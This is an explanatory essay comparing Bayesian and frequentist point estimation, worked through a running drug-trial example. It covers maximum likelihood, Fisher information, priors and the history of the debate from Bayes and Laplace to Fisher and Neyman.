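# Bayesian and Frequentist Point Estimation: What a Prior Adds and When Maximum Likelihood Is Enough

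## Point estimates and the two meanings of probability

Point estimation uses data to calculate a single best value for an unknown quantity, such as the average income in a city or the share of patients who respond to a drug. Frequentists calculate this value from the data and a model of how the data arose, and they judge a method by how it performs over many repeated uses. Bayesians also use a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity that does not depend on the present data. They update the prior with the data and take their estimate from the result.

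Suppose that doctors give a new drug to 12 patients and 3 of them respond. One statistician divides 3 by 12 and estimates the drug's response rate at 25%. Another expects a response rate of 40%, based on earlier drugs of the same kind, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 patients. That is like adding 20 patients, 8 of whom responded, so the second estimate is 11 out of 32, or about 34%. Both statisticians used the same trial data and calculated correctly, but they disagree about whether the earlier drugs should count.

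### Estimators and their errors

Both answers depend on a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each possible value of the unknown quantity. The usual model for the drug trial assumes that every patient has the same chance of responding and that one patient's response doesn't affect another's. That chance is the unknown quantity to be estimated, called the parameter and written θ. Each value of θ fixes the probability of every possible result. If θ is 30%, for instance, a trial of 12 patients will have 3 responders about 24% of the time, 4 about 23% of the time, and none about 1% of the time.

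An estimator is a rule that gives a value for θ from any data the trial might produce. An estimate is the value it gives for the data actually observed. "Divide the responders by the patients" is an estimator, and 25% is an estimate. If the doctors ran the trial again with other patients, the estimator could give a different value, but θ would not change. Fisher (1922) complained that statisticians customarily used the same name for the true value and their estimate of it.

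What makes an estimator good? The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, who did more than anyone to build the frequentist theory, approached the question through a single vague word. An estimate is a number that "presumably" lies close to the true value, wrote Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, and the only established mathematics with any bearing on "presumably" is the calculus of probability. So a frequentist imagines the trial running over and over with θ fixed, and looks at how the estimator's values scatter. Write T for the estimator and E for the average over all those imagined trials. Three quantities describe the scatter:

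- bias = E(T) − θ, the distance from the truth to the estimator's average value;
- variance = E[(T − E(T))²], the average squared distance of the estimator from its own average;
- mean squared error = E[(T − θ)²], the average squared distance of the estimator from the truth.

A simple identity connects them. The error T − θ is the sum of T − E(T), which changes from trial to trial, and E(T) − θ, which does not. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because T − E(T) does. Hence

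mean squared error = variance + bias².

The proportion of responders is unbiased, since its average over repeated trials is exactly θ. Its mean squared error therefore equals its variance, which is θ(1 − θ)/12 with 12 patients. If θ is 30%, the variance is 0.0175, and its square root, about 13 percentage points, is the typical size of the error. A rule that always estimates 40%, whatever the data, has no variance. When θ is 30%, its bias is 10 points, so its mean squared error is only 0.01, lower than the proportion's. But if θ is 10%, the fixed rule has a mean squared error of 0.09, twelve times the proportion's 0.0075. Which rule has the smaller error depends on θ, which is unknown, and much of the argument over priors grows out of this fact.

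Choosing the unbiased estimator with the smallest variance can be a mistake. *Schools of thought for statistical inference*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives an example from the textbook by Cox and Hinkley.

 

*Schools of thought for statistical inference* gives the example of doctors who test a drug on one patient at a time and stop at the first who responds, so the data are just the number of patients treated, x. If the drug's response rate is θ, the chance of stopping at patient x is (1 − θ)^(x−1) θ. An estimator t(x) is unbiased only if the sum t(1) + t(2)(1 − θ) + t(3)(1 − θ)² + … equals 1 for every possible θ, which happens only when t(1) is 1 and every other t(x) is 0. The only unbiased estimator is therefore 100% if the first patient responds and 0% otherwise, even though the drug has worked on a later patient. The notes recommend a small mean squared error as the better criterion,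 because it allows a little bias in exchange for less variance.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Bayesians and frequentists use the same mathematics of probability. They part company over what the numbers mean.

One meaning of probability is long-run frequency. Saying that a patient has a 30% chance of responding means that 30% of a long series of similar patients would respond. This works well for data, since doctors can treat more patients, but badly for θ, since the drug has only one response rate and it does not vary from one repetition to the next. Neyman made the point with the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know the digit, but it was fixed, so it was not a random variable. Similarly, he held that the probability that the average income of Londoners in 1935 lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one, and that only finding out the income would settle which. A digit of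 π drawn at random is a random variable, because the drawing can be repeated and each digit has a frequency.

The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects a claim to be true given what they know. A standard way to define this uses betting. If a ticket pays £1 when a claim turns out true, a person's probability for the claim is the price they regard as fair for the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) describes the argument that these prices should follow the rules of probability, because anyone whose prices break the rules can face a set of bets on which they are sure to lose. Beliefs can concern fixed facts as well as repeatable events. A doctor can give a 60% probability to the claim that a drug's response rate θ lies between 30% and 50% while regarding θ as fixed, because the probability describes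 the doctor's knowledge. Neyman acknowledged that on the rival theory of the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, earlier economic knowledge could give the London income any probability between zero and one. He compared the choice between systems of probability to the choice between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, and did not call Jeffreys's theory wrong.

Both readings have problems. A frequency is counted within a series of cases, and it is often unclear whether that series should be all patients, patients of the same age, or patients of the same age with the same illness at the same stage. If the class is narrow enough, it holds a single patient, whose frequency of responding is again zero or one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If probability is a degree of belief, it is unclear whose belief counts and how far reason constrains it. The economist John Maynard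 Keynes held that evidence supports a conclusion to a definite logical degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, his Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey replied that he could not discern these logical relations and that other people disagreed about them. Ramsey went on to treat probability as personal.

### Three disagreements that come apart

Two statisticians who disagree over 25% and 34% may disagree about what probability means or about whether information from outside the data should enter an estimate. They may also disagree about whether to judge a method by its performance over repeated samples or by its result for the one sample in hand. Writers often treat these as a single dispute, and people's answers do tend to go together, but they need not.

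Frequentists can also use outside information when it is a known frequency. In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists*, the American statistician Bradley Efron describes a physicist expecting twin boys who wanted to know the chance that they were identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twin pairs are identical. Among 12 pairs, then, 4 are identical, and half of those, 2 pairs, are both boys. The other 8 are fraternal, and a quarter of those, also 2 pairs, are both boys. The chance that her twins are identical is therefore one half. This is a Bayesian calculation with a prior of one third, but a frequentist can accept it because the prior is a frequency that anyone can check. Efron says that "using" Bayes' rule does not make one a Bayesian, but always using it does. Neyman himself accepted Bayes' theorem as a perfect solution in theory when the parameter really is a random variable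 with a known distribution. He objected that parameters are rarely random, and that even when they are, their distribution is usually unknown. If the new drug were a random draw from a large register of drugs with known response rates, he would have had no objection in principle to using the register.

Conversely, a person can hold that probability is belief and still leave the earlier drugs out of the prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every value of the unknown the same prior probability, and Jeffreys looked for priors that express ignorance. Long-run performance matters to Bayesians too. *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* (Bayarri and Berger, 2003) argues that something would be seriously wrong if a Bayesian regularly gave ranges with a stated 90% chance of containing the unknown, and only 70% of them contained it.

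Treating the disagreements as one leads to definitions that one side rejects. The statistician Larry Wasserman described Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, without frequency guarantees. Gelman replied in *Against overly restrictive definitions*, accepting Wasserman's account of frequentism but denying that the probabilities in his own Bayesian work were more subjective than the normal distributions and other standard models in frequentist textbooks. He has a point, since the statistician who answers 25% also relies on an assumption from outside the data, that all 12 patients had the same chance of responding.

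### How the dispute arose

Bayes's essay, which his friend Richard Price sent for publication after his death and which appeared in 1763, deals with the problem of the drug trial, which is to find the probability that an event's chance lies between two given values after it has happened and failed a known number of times. Laplace gave a much fuller treatment in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes. Later writers called their method inverse probability. According to Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, it survived considerable nineteenth-century criticism largely because nobody had a systematic alternative. The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, who had learned inverse probability as a student at Cambridge, moved away from it between 1912 and 1922 and replaced it with a method that chooses the parameter value under which the observed data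 are most probable. Neyman, working with Egon Pearson, then recast statistics as a search for procedures with the best long-run performance. According to Lehmann (1994), in *Jerzy Neyman*, this approach dominated theoretical statistics for decades. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, dates the eclipse of inverse probability to the work of Fisher and Neyman.

Fisher and Neyman disagreed, though, and Fisher attacked Neyman's work often and caustically. He thought that Neyman's confidence intervals could contain the true value as often as promised and still misrepresent how much a particular sample revealed. Neyman defended the intervals by their long-run success rate: a statistician who always uses 99% intervals will be right in about 99% of cases, even if every case concerns a different problem. Later writers called both men "frequentist", a word that came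 into common use only in the 1950s, when Bayesians wanted a name for everyone else. Neyman (1977) was happy to use it for his own theory. It fits Fisher less well, and Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, list an approach descended from his work as a third mode of inference beside the Bayesian and the frequentist.

Both frequentists and Bayesians contributed to the Bayesian revival. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a Columbia University statistician, used priors as a mathematical device to construct procedures, which he judged by their performance over repeated samples. Leonard Jimmie Savage went further in a 1954 book that built a theory of rational decision on personal probability, drawing on the ideas of Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Savage adopted a fully Bayesian position only some years later, as did Dennis Lindley in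 Britain, who became one of its firmest advocates. Calculation remained an obstacle until late in the century. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) describes how computer simulation then made it possible to apply Bayesian methods to complicated models. Statisticians now use both approaches, often in the same piece of work. Bayarri and Berger found that disagreement over methods had lessened considerably by 2003, though they thought the debate over principles should continue. Helland and colleagues observe that the two schools often reach similar results.

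## How maximum likelihood estimates from data and a model

The statistician who answered 25% divided 3 responders by 12 patients. The theory behind that division is maximum likelihood, which also covers problems where no rule is obvious. Fisher replaced inverse probability with this method.

### From the likelihood to the estimate

Suppose that the first three patients responded and the other nine did not. Multiplying the 12 patients' probabilities gives that sequence a probability of θ³(1 − θ)⁹. Three responders can fall among 12 patients in 220 different orders, all equally probable, so the probability of three responders in any order is 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. This expression, treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is the likelihood. It is 8.5% when θ is 10%, 25.8% when θ is 25%, 14.2% when θ is 40% and 5.4% when θ is 50%. Statisticians usually drop the factor 220 because it is the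 same for every θ and so does not affect where the likelihood peaks.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ at which the likelihood peaks. To find the exact peak, take the logarithm. It turns the product into a sum, and it rises and falls with the likelihood, so the peak stays where it was:

log-likelihood = 3 log θ + 9 log(1 − θ).

The slope of this curve is 3/θ − 9/(1 − θ). At the peak the slope is zero, so 3(1 − θ) = 9θ, and θ = 3/12. The slope is positive below that value and negative above it, so the curve has only one peak. With x responders among n patients, the same steps give x/n.

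Maximum likelihood works the same way for measurements. Suppose three patients have blood pressure readings of 118, 121 and 127, and the model is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The log-likelihood of μ is a constant minus [(118 − μ)² + (121 − μ)² + (127 − μ)²] / 2σ². It is highest when the sum of squares is lowest, which happens when μ is the average, 122. For the same reason, least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is maximum likelihood with normally distributed errors. According to Stigler's *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007), Gauss derived least squares in 1809 by a similar argument, though with a flat prior.

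### Why a likelihood is not a probability for θ

The 25.8% is the probability of three responders if the response rate is 25%, not the probability that the response rate is 25%. For any fixed θ, the probabilities of 0 through 12 responders add up to one. When the data are fixed and θ varies, the area under the likelihood curve need not be one, and for 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ it is 1/13. Only the ratios between likelihoods carry information. A drug with a 40% response rate would produce three responders in twelve about 55% as often as a drug with a 25% rate.

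Fisher himself took years to separate likelihood from probability. As an undergraduate in 1912, he called the parameter values that maximize the likelihood the "most probable" ones. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, admitted basing the method on inverse probability and proposed the word "likelihood" for the relative frequencies with which different parameter values would yield the observed sample. He accepted that, under this distinction, a sample by itself gives no probability that θ lies between two named values. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, illustrated the difference with an example. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of two probabilities when A and B exclude each other, but the likelihood of "A or B" is like "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state until they know which man is meant.

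### Fisher's reasons for reporting the peak

The peak of the likelihood is not the most probable value of θ, so reporting it needs some other justification. Lagrange and Daniel Bernoulli had maximised the probability of the data in the eighteenth century, but Stigler finds no reasoned defence of the practice in their work. Karl Pearson, who edited the journal *Biometrika*, rejected a short paper by Fisher in 1916 mainly because it gave no convincing rationale for the method. Pearson also pointed to a footnote by Kirstine Smith, who had observed that for continuous measurements the maximised quantity is a probability density, not a probability, and had doubted that there was any special reason to prefer its peak.

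Fisher in effect gave his answer in his 1922 paper, which set out three criteria for a good estimate. All three concern the estimate's relation to the population and the sample, and none requires a prior.

A method is consistent if it would give the true value when applied to the whole population. Modern writers usually define consistency as a limit, meaning that the estimate approaches θ as the sample grows. The proportion of responders is consistent, but so are many poor methods. Fisher's example was the spread of a normal distribution, which can be estimated from the average absolute deviation or the average squared deviation. Both methods are consistent, but the one based on absolute deviations needs about 14% more observations to reach the same accuracy.

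Among estimators whose values follow a normal distribution in large samples, the efficient one has the smallest standard error, which is the square root of the estimator's variance.

Sufficiency is a stronger property. An estimate is sufficient if nothing else calculated from the same sample adds information about θ. In the drug trial, the number of responders is sufficient. Given three responders, each of the 220 possible orders is equally probable whatever θ is, so the order adds no information about the response rate.

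Fisher at first believed that maximum likelihood always produced a sufficient estimate, and said so in the abstract of his talk to the Royal Society in November 1921. By the time the full paper appeared he had doubts, writing that no proof he could offer satisfied him and inviting readers to judge for themselves. The claim was wrong because some models have no single-number summary that holds all the information in the sample, and by 1925 he had based the theory on efficiency instead. Stigler thinks the mistake was productive, since without it Fisher might not have rushed to complete the theory.

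Fisher also valued the method because its answer does not depend on the scale of measurement. A response rate of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, and the likelihood written in terms of the odds peaks at exactly 1/3, because relabelling each value of θ leaves the height of the curve above it unchanged. This property, invariance, fails for a flat prior, which was one of Fisher's main complaints against inverse probability. Efron (1998) points out in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century* that it also fails for unbiased estimators. The proportion 3/12 is an unbiased estimate of θ, but its square, 6.25%, is not an unbiased estimate of θ², the chance that two given patients both respond. The unbiased estimate of that chance is (3 × 2)/(12 × 11), or 4.5%. No unbiased estimator of the odds exists, because the average of any estimator over repeated trials stays finite as θ approaches 100%, while the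 odds grow without limit.

The relabelling argument strictly covers only quantities that correspond one to one with θ. The quantity θ(1 − θ) does not, because it has the same value at θ = 25% and θ = 75%. For such quantities, statisticians by convention substitute the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ into the formula and call the result a maximum-likelihood estimate too.

### Fisher information and the standard error

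The shape of the log-likelihood also shows how precisely the data determine the estimate. If the curve falls steeply on both sides of its peak, values slightly away from the peak fit the data much worse. If the curve is nearly flat there, a wide range of values fits almost as well. Fisher information measures the curvature of the log-likelihood as the average, over repeated samples, of minus its second derivative.

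With x responders among n patients, minus the second derivative is x/θ² + (n − x)/(1 − θ)². On average x is nθ, and substituting this gives

I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1 − θ) = n/[θ(1 − θ)].

For a normal mean, the information is n/σ². In large samples, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is close to 1/I(θ), so its standard error is close to 1/√I(θ). Since θ is unknown, statisticians replace it with the estimate in this formula. With 12 patients and an estimate of 25%, the information is 12/(0.25 × 0.75) = 64, and the standard error is 0.125. With 1,200 patients and the same proportion, the information would be 6,400 and the standard error 0.0125.

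A standard error of 12.5 percentage points is large for an estimate of 25%. The usual range, two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0% to 50%. The true response rate cannot be 0%, because three patients responded. The range includes 0% because it relies on the normal approximation, which is rough for 12 patients.

Information also sets a limit on what other estimators can do. Take the slope of the log-likelihood at the true θ. Over repeated samples this slope averages zero, and its variance equals I(θ). If T is any unbiased estimator, the average of T rises exactly as fast as θ does, and from this it follows that the covariance of T with the slope is 1. The square of a covariance is never larger than the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ var(T) × I(θ), or

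var(T) ≥ 1/I(θ).

This is the Cramér–Rao bound, named after the statisticians Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao, though Fisher had a large-sample version in 1925. In the drug trial the bound is θ(1 − θ)/12, which equals the variance of the proportion of responders. No unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than this proportion, whatever the value of θ or the number of patients. Biased estimators can have a smaller mean squared error at some values of θ, as the rule that always answers 40% does when θ is 30%.

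### When the method is consistent and efficient

Fisher's proofs left many assumptions unstated, and later mathematicians spent decades supplying them. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) gives a version of the conditions Cramér used. Under these conditions, the observations are independent and come from one distribution in the model. Different parameter values give different distributions, since otherwise no amount of data could distinguish them. The range of possible observations does not depend on the parameter, the true parameter value is not at the edge of its permitted range, and the density changes smoothly with the parameter. The information is positive and finite, and the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows.

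Under these conditions, the equation that sets the slope to zero has a solution that converges to the true value, with a variance close to 1/I(θ) in large samples. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this solution is the highest peak if the curve has several. The drug trial avoids this problem because its log-likelihood has only one peak, and it meets the other conditions unless θ is 0% or 100%. Where a condition fails, maximum likelihood can give very poor estimates.

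Even where they all hold, maximum likelihood is efficient only in comparison with estimators whose large-sample behaviour does not change abruptly from one value of θ to the next. In 1930 the American statistician Harold Hotelling wrote to Fisher that anyone who knew the true value could devise an estimator with as small a variance as they liked, and that someone might adopt such an estimator by chance. Requiring consistency does not rule this out. In 1951 Joseph Hodges took the mean of a normal sample of size n with variance 1 and multiplied it by a fixed fraction whenever it lay within n^(−1/4) of zero. With a fraction of one half, the variance in large samples is a quarter of the usual one when the true value is exactly zero, and the same as usual everywhere else. Lucien Le Cam then proved that such gains are confined to isolated or otherwise negligible sets of parameter values, and that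 the estimator has larger errors at nearby values. Stigler treats Hodges's example as ingenious but minor.

It is less clear what any of this guarantees for 12 patients. Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences says that "not much can be said" about small samples, and Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, doubt that a justification from large samples is relevant to industrial risk, where data are often scarce. Efron, however, holds that maximum likelihood quite reliably comes close to the best possible estimate even in small samples. This is a judgement from experience, not a theorem, but it seems fair for simple models like the one in the drug trial.

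### What the estimate takes from outside the data

Maximum likelihood needs a model but no prior, although its advocates often recommend it as a method that adds nothing to the data. If a statistician models the three blood pressure readings with a normal distribution, the estimate is their average, 122. If the model is a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the likelihood is highest where the sum of the absolute distances to the readings is lowest. That is the middle reading, 121. Fisher called the choice of model "specification" and left it entirely to the practical statistician.

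The model specifies which observations share a parameter. If each of the 12 patients had their own response rate instead of a shared θ, the likelihood would be highest with rates of 100% for the three responders and 0% for the others, and the observed sequence would have probability 1. Under a shared rate of 25%, its probability is about 1 in 850. The model with separate rates therefore has the higher maximum likelihood even though it is useless, so the statistician needs another reason to choose a shared rate.

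In *Exploration of Old Ideas*, Kadane (2020), a committed Bayesian, shows how maximum likelihood can fail with unseen data. The squared deviations of the three blood pressure readings from 122 add up to 42, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 42/3, or 14. If there were three more patients whose readings nobody recorded, and those readings were treated as parameters too, the likelihood would be highest with all three equal to 122. They would add nothing to the sum of squares, but the divisor would become 6, and the estimated variance would fall to 7. As more imaginary patients are added, the estimate approaches zero. Averaging over the unseen readings instead of maximising avoids this problem, but Kadane argues that averaging requires a distribution, and that giving unknown quantities distributions means accepting the Bayesian position.

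That conclusion goes too far, because given μ and σ², the normal model already supplies a distribution for any unseen reading, and averaging over it restores the original estimate of 14 without a prior for μ or σ². The example does show that the rule "maximise over everything unknown" is wrong, and that the analyst has to choose which unknowns to maximise over and which to average over. There may be no general definition that settles this choice. *What is the likelihood function?*, a Harvard IQSS blog post, reproduces the abstract of a 1992 paper in which Bayarri and DeGroot argue that a rigorous general definition of a likelihood function is impossible.

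Kadane's other example is harder to answer. Children in several classes sit an examination. Classical advice is to treat each child's ability as a fixed parameter if the investigator cares about the individual children, but to give the abilities a distribution if the investigator wants to compare classes. Yet the model is supposed to describe how the data arose, which does not depend on the investigator's interests. A frequentist can reply that a distribution of ability across many children is a frequency, which can be estimated from data, whereas a single drug has one response rate. This explains why a distribution is acceptable for the children, but not why its use should depend on the investigator's question.

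Reporting the peak of the likelihood as the estimate is a further decision. The likelihood of the other statistician's estimate, 34%, is 78% of the likelihood of 25%, and Fisher warned that values with a likelihood not much below the maximum cannot be deemed unlikely. The likelihood also does not include the cost of errors. Keller and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer who must decide from a sample of light bulbs whether to sell a batch, sell it cheaply or scrap it. Overrating a bad batch may cost the manufacturer far more than underrating a good one.

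The frequentist's best reply is that data can contradict a model's predictions. Fisher wrote that the statistician can test afterwards whether the chosen model is adequate, and he credited Pearson with an objective way to do so, which is to calculate how often a sample from the proposed population would fit worse than the observed one. If that would almost never happen, the model is probably wrong. The reply is sound, but a test needs enough data to detect a false model. Suppose the doctors suspect that the first six patients differed from the last six, and that all three responders were in the first six. If all twelve patients had the same response rate, a split that lopsided in either direction would still happen in 18% of trials with three responders. A trial of twelve patients is therefore unlikely to show that a model is false unless the model is badly wrong.

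### Other frequentist estimators

Judging estimators by their long-run performance does not favor maximum likelihood in advance. Pearson's method of moments chooses the parameter so that averages under the model match averages in the sample. For the drug trial, it sets 12θ equal to 3 and gives 25%, the same as maximum likelihood. In other problems the two estimates differ, and much of Fisher's 1922 paper shows how much information the method of moments could waste. He imagined lines drawn at random angles through a fixed point and crossing a wall. The crossings cluster around the spot opposite the point. The average of 100 crossings locates that spot no more accurately than a single crossing does, but the middle crossing of a large sample locates it well. For one of Pearson's families of skewed curves, Fisher calculated that the method of moments used less than 3% of the available information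 about the curve's shape in one case and 27% in another.

Another approach is to choose the unbiased estimator with the smallest variance. For the variance of a normal distribution, this means dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. Maximum likelihood divides by n instead, so its estimate is too low on average, but it has the smaller mean squared error whatever the true variance. With 12 observations, its mean squared error is about 0.16σ⁴, compared with 0.18σ⁴ for the unbiased estimate.

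## How Bayes' theorem revises a prior

The statisticians who answered 25% and 34% for the drug trial used the same likelihood, but the second multiplied it by a prior. Bayes' theorem turns that product into a probability distribution for θ.

### From events to a parameter

For two events A and B, write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. The probability that both happen equals P(B) × P(A | B), and it also equals P(A) × P(B | A). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(B) gives the theorem:

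P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a doctor is sure that a new drug's response rate is either 25% or 40%, and thinks the two equally probable. In a trial, three of 12 patients respond, a result that has a probability of 25.8% at the lower rate and 14.2% at the higher. The lower rate now has a probability of 25.8/(25.8 + 14.2), or 65%. A doctor who began with a probability of only 25% for the lower rate, because earlier drugs had done better, would finish at 38%. Both doctors multiply their odds on the lower rate by the same factor, 25.8/14.2, or about 1.8, so their final probabilities differ only because their priors did.

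A real response rate can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. The prior is then a density p(θ), a curve whose area over any range is the probability that θ lies in that range, and the theorem becomes

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The left-hand side is the posterior, and p(data | θ) is the likelihood. The integral is a single number, the same for every θ, and dividing by it makes the area under the posterior equal one. Statisticians usually leave it out and write

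posterior ∝ likelihood × prior,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior gives the probability that θ lies between any two values, which a sample alone cannot give.

### Bayes's table

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes proved the rule for events and then applied it to a thought experiment. Someone throws a ball onto a level square table, where it is equally likely to stop in any two regions of equal area, and draws a line through the stopping point parallel to one edge. They then throw another ball n times and count how often it stops on one chosen side of the line. The chance of this on each throw is θ, the fraction of the table on that side. Since the first ball is equally likely to put the line anywhere, θ has a flat prior.

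Bayes proved that after p successes and q failures, the probability that θ lies between two values is the share of the area under the curve θ^p(1 − θ)^q that falls between them. With 3 successes and 9 failures, the curve is the likelihood from the drug trial.

Bayes proved his rule for balls thrown on a table, so he needed a reason to use it for other problems, such as how well a drug works. In a note after the proof, he argued that if we know nothing about an event before the trials, we have no reason to think it should "rather happen any one possible number of times than another". The table has the same property, because before anyone throws a ball, every count from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). For 12 throws this is 1/13, which is also the area under the drug trial's likelihood curve. Conversely, if every count is equally likely for every n, the prior must be flat. The probability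 of n successes in n trials is the prior average of θ^n, and only the flat prior makes this average 1/(n + 1) for every n.

In his covering letter, Price explains why Bayes argued in this roundabout way. Bayes first assumed that θ was equally likely to lie in any two intervals of the same length, but he came to doubt that everyone would find this reasonable, so he kept the assumption out of the proof.

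Ritov (2025) argues in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that Bayes's own prior described a physical set-up rather than anyone's belief, although Bayes's name now stands for the use of prior beliefs. For Bayes's table, the flat prior is as exact as the binomial model, since both follow from how the balls fall. Ritov adds that the table need not be level. If all n + 1 throws follow the same distribution, the first ball is equally likely to take any place in the order of the stopping points, and every count again has probability 1/(n + 1). Ritov also points out that Bayes did not ask how to combine partial knowledge with new evidence, the problem facing the statistician who expects 40%.

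This reading fits the table better than the note. No mechanism draws a drug's response rate at random, so a flat prior for it rests on someone's knowledge, which gives them no reason to favour one count over another. Ritov takes the result to apply only where the underlying mechanism justifies the flat prior. Yet Bayes said he would "take for granted" that the rule covers any event about whose probability nothing is known. Ritov thinks Price has a better claim than Bayes to be the first Bayesian. In his appendix to the essay, Price observed that people who have learned that nature is generally regular will often, after one or a few experiments, expect the same result again much more strongly than they could without that knowledge.

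### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace stated the theorem more generally and, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), gave the example of an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result had a probability of 1/4 if only one ball is white, and was certain if both are. Laplace treated the two cases as equally probable beforehand, so their posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5, and the probability that the next draw is white is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10. But if someone had coloured each ball by tossing a coin, the mixed urn would have been twice as probable beforehand as the all-white one, and the probability would be 5/6. When the causes are not equally probable beforehand, Laplace multiplied the probability of the data under each cause by the probability of that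 cause.

Applied to an event whose probability could be anything from zero to one, with a flat prior, the same reasoning gives the rule of succession. After x successes in n trials, the probability of a success on the next trial is

(x + 1)/(n + 2).

For the drug trial this is 4/14, or 28.6%. Laplace's example was the sunrise. If the sun had risen on each of the 1,826,213 days of recorded history, the odds that it would rise the next day were 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, thinks Laplace may have been ridiculed more for this than for anything else he wrote. The ridicule is a little unfair, because Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. A flat prior is suitable only for someone who knows nothing beyond the count.

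The rule also assigns low probabilities to general laws. If all 12 patients had responded, the next patient would have a 93% chance of responding, but the chance that all of the first 1,000 patients would respond would be only 13/1,001, or 1.3%. The philosopher C. D. Broad published a version of this result in 1918. According to Zabell, Broad's contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for the hope of justifying induction by probability.

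### The drug trial with a prior of 40%

To represent an expected response rate of 40%, a statistician can use a beta distribution. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(8,12) has a mean of 8/20, or 40%, and puts about 94% of its probability between 20% and 60%. Multiplying it by the likelihood only requires adding exponents:

θ³(1 − θ)⁹ × θ⁷(1 − θ)¹¹ = θ¹⁰(1 − θ)²⁰.

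The result is proportional to the Beta(11,21) density. The mean of this distribution is 11/32, or about 0.344, which is the second statistician's estimate. The posterior's median and peak differ slightly from the mean, and which one to report depends on the loss function. The standard deviation falls from 10.7 percentage points before the trial to 8.3 after it.

With x responders among n patients, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Write m for a + b, the prior weight. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the proportion of responders:

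m/(m + n) × prior mean + n/(m + n) × x/n = 20/32 × 0.40 + 12/32 × 0.25 = 0.344.

The trial has a weight of 12/32, or 37.5%. If it had included 120 patients, 30 of whom responded, its weight would have been 120/140 and the estimate 27.1%. Laplace's rule uses the flat prior, Beta(1,1), which is equivalent to adding two patients, one of whom responded.

Beta distributions are conjugate to the binomial likelihood, so any beta prior leads to a beta posterior. With a conjugate prior, the analyst can find the posterior without computing an integral. Sosa and colleagues give other conjugate pairs, such as the gamma distribution for the mean of Poisson counts.

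### Normal means and precisions

The same thing happens with a normal mean. The three blood pressure readings average 122. Suppose that such readings vary around the true mean μ with a known variance of 36, and that the prior for μ is normal with mean 130 and variance 36. The logarithm of the posterior is then a constant minus

(μ − 130)²/72 + 3(μ − 122)²/72.

The sum of two quadratics is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal. The inverse of a variance is called a precision, and the precisions add. The prior's is 1/36 and the data's is 3/36, so the posterior's is 4/36, which makes its variance 9. Its mean weights each source by its precision: 1/4 × 130 + 3/4 × 122 = 124. For a prior with mean μ₀ and variance τ², and n readings with average ȳ and variance σ²,

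posterior mean = (μ₀/τ² + nȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

The precision of the n readings, n/σ², is their Fisher information. The prior's weight, measured in readings, is its precision divided by the information in one reading, or m = σ²/τ². Here m = 1, so the prior has the same weight as one reading.

### What it means to be worth 20 patients

Suppose the doctors analyse the trial in two batches of six patients, and all three responders are in the first. The first batch updates Beta(8,12) to Beta(11,15), which has a mean of 42%. This becomes the prior for the second batch, and the six non-responders in that batch update it to Beta(11,21), the same posterior as analysing all twelve patients at once. The two methods agree for any prior, provided the patients' responses are independent given θ, because the likelihood of the whole trial is the product of the likelihoods of its parts.

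A prior can therefore represent an earlier batch of data. Someone who began with the flat prior and saw 7 responders among 18 patients would end up with Beta(8,12). Its weight is 20 because the flat prior counts as two patients on top of the 18 observed.

The earlier batch does not have to be real, though, and when it is, the prior is usually worth fewer patients than the batch contained. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6, because they could build a prior from the placebo groups of eight earlier trials. Those groups contained 513 patients, but their response rates ranged from 12% to 37%. Because rates varied so much between trials, the earlier data leave the rate in a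 new trial uncertain, and Neuenschwander and colleagues calculate that the prior was worth about 36 patients.

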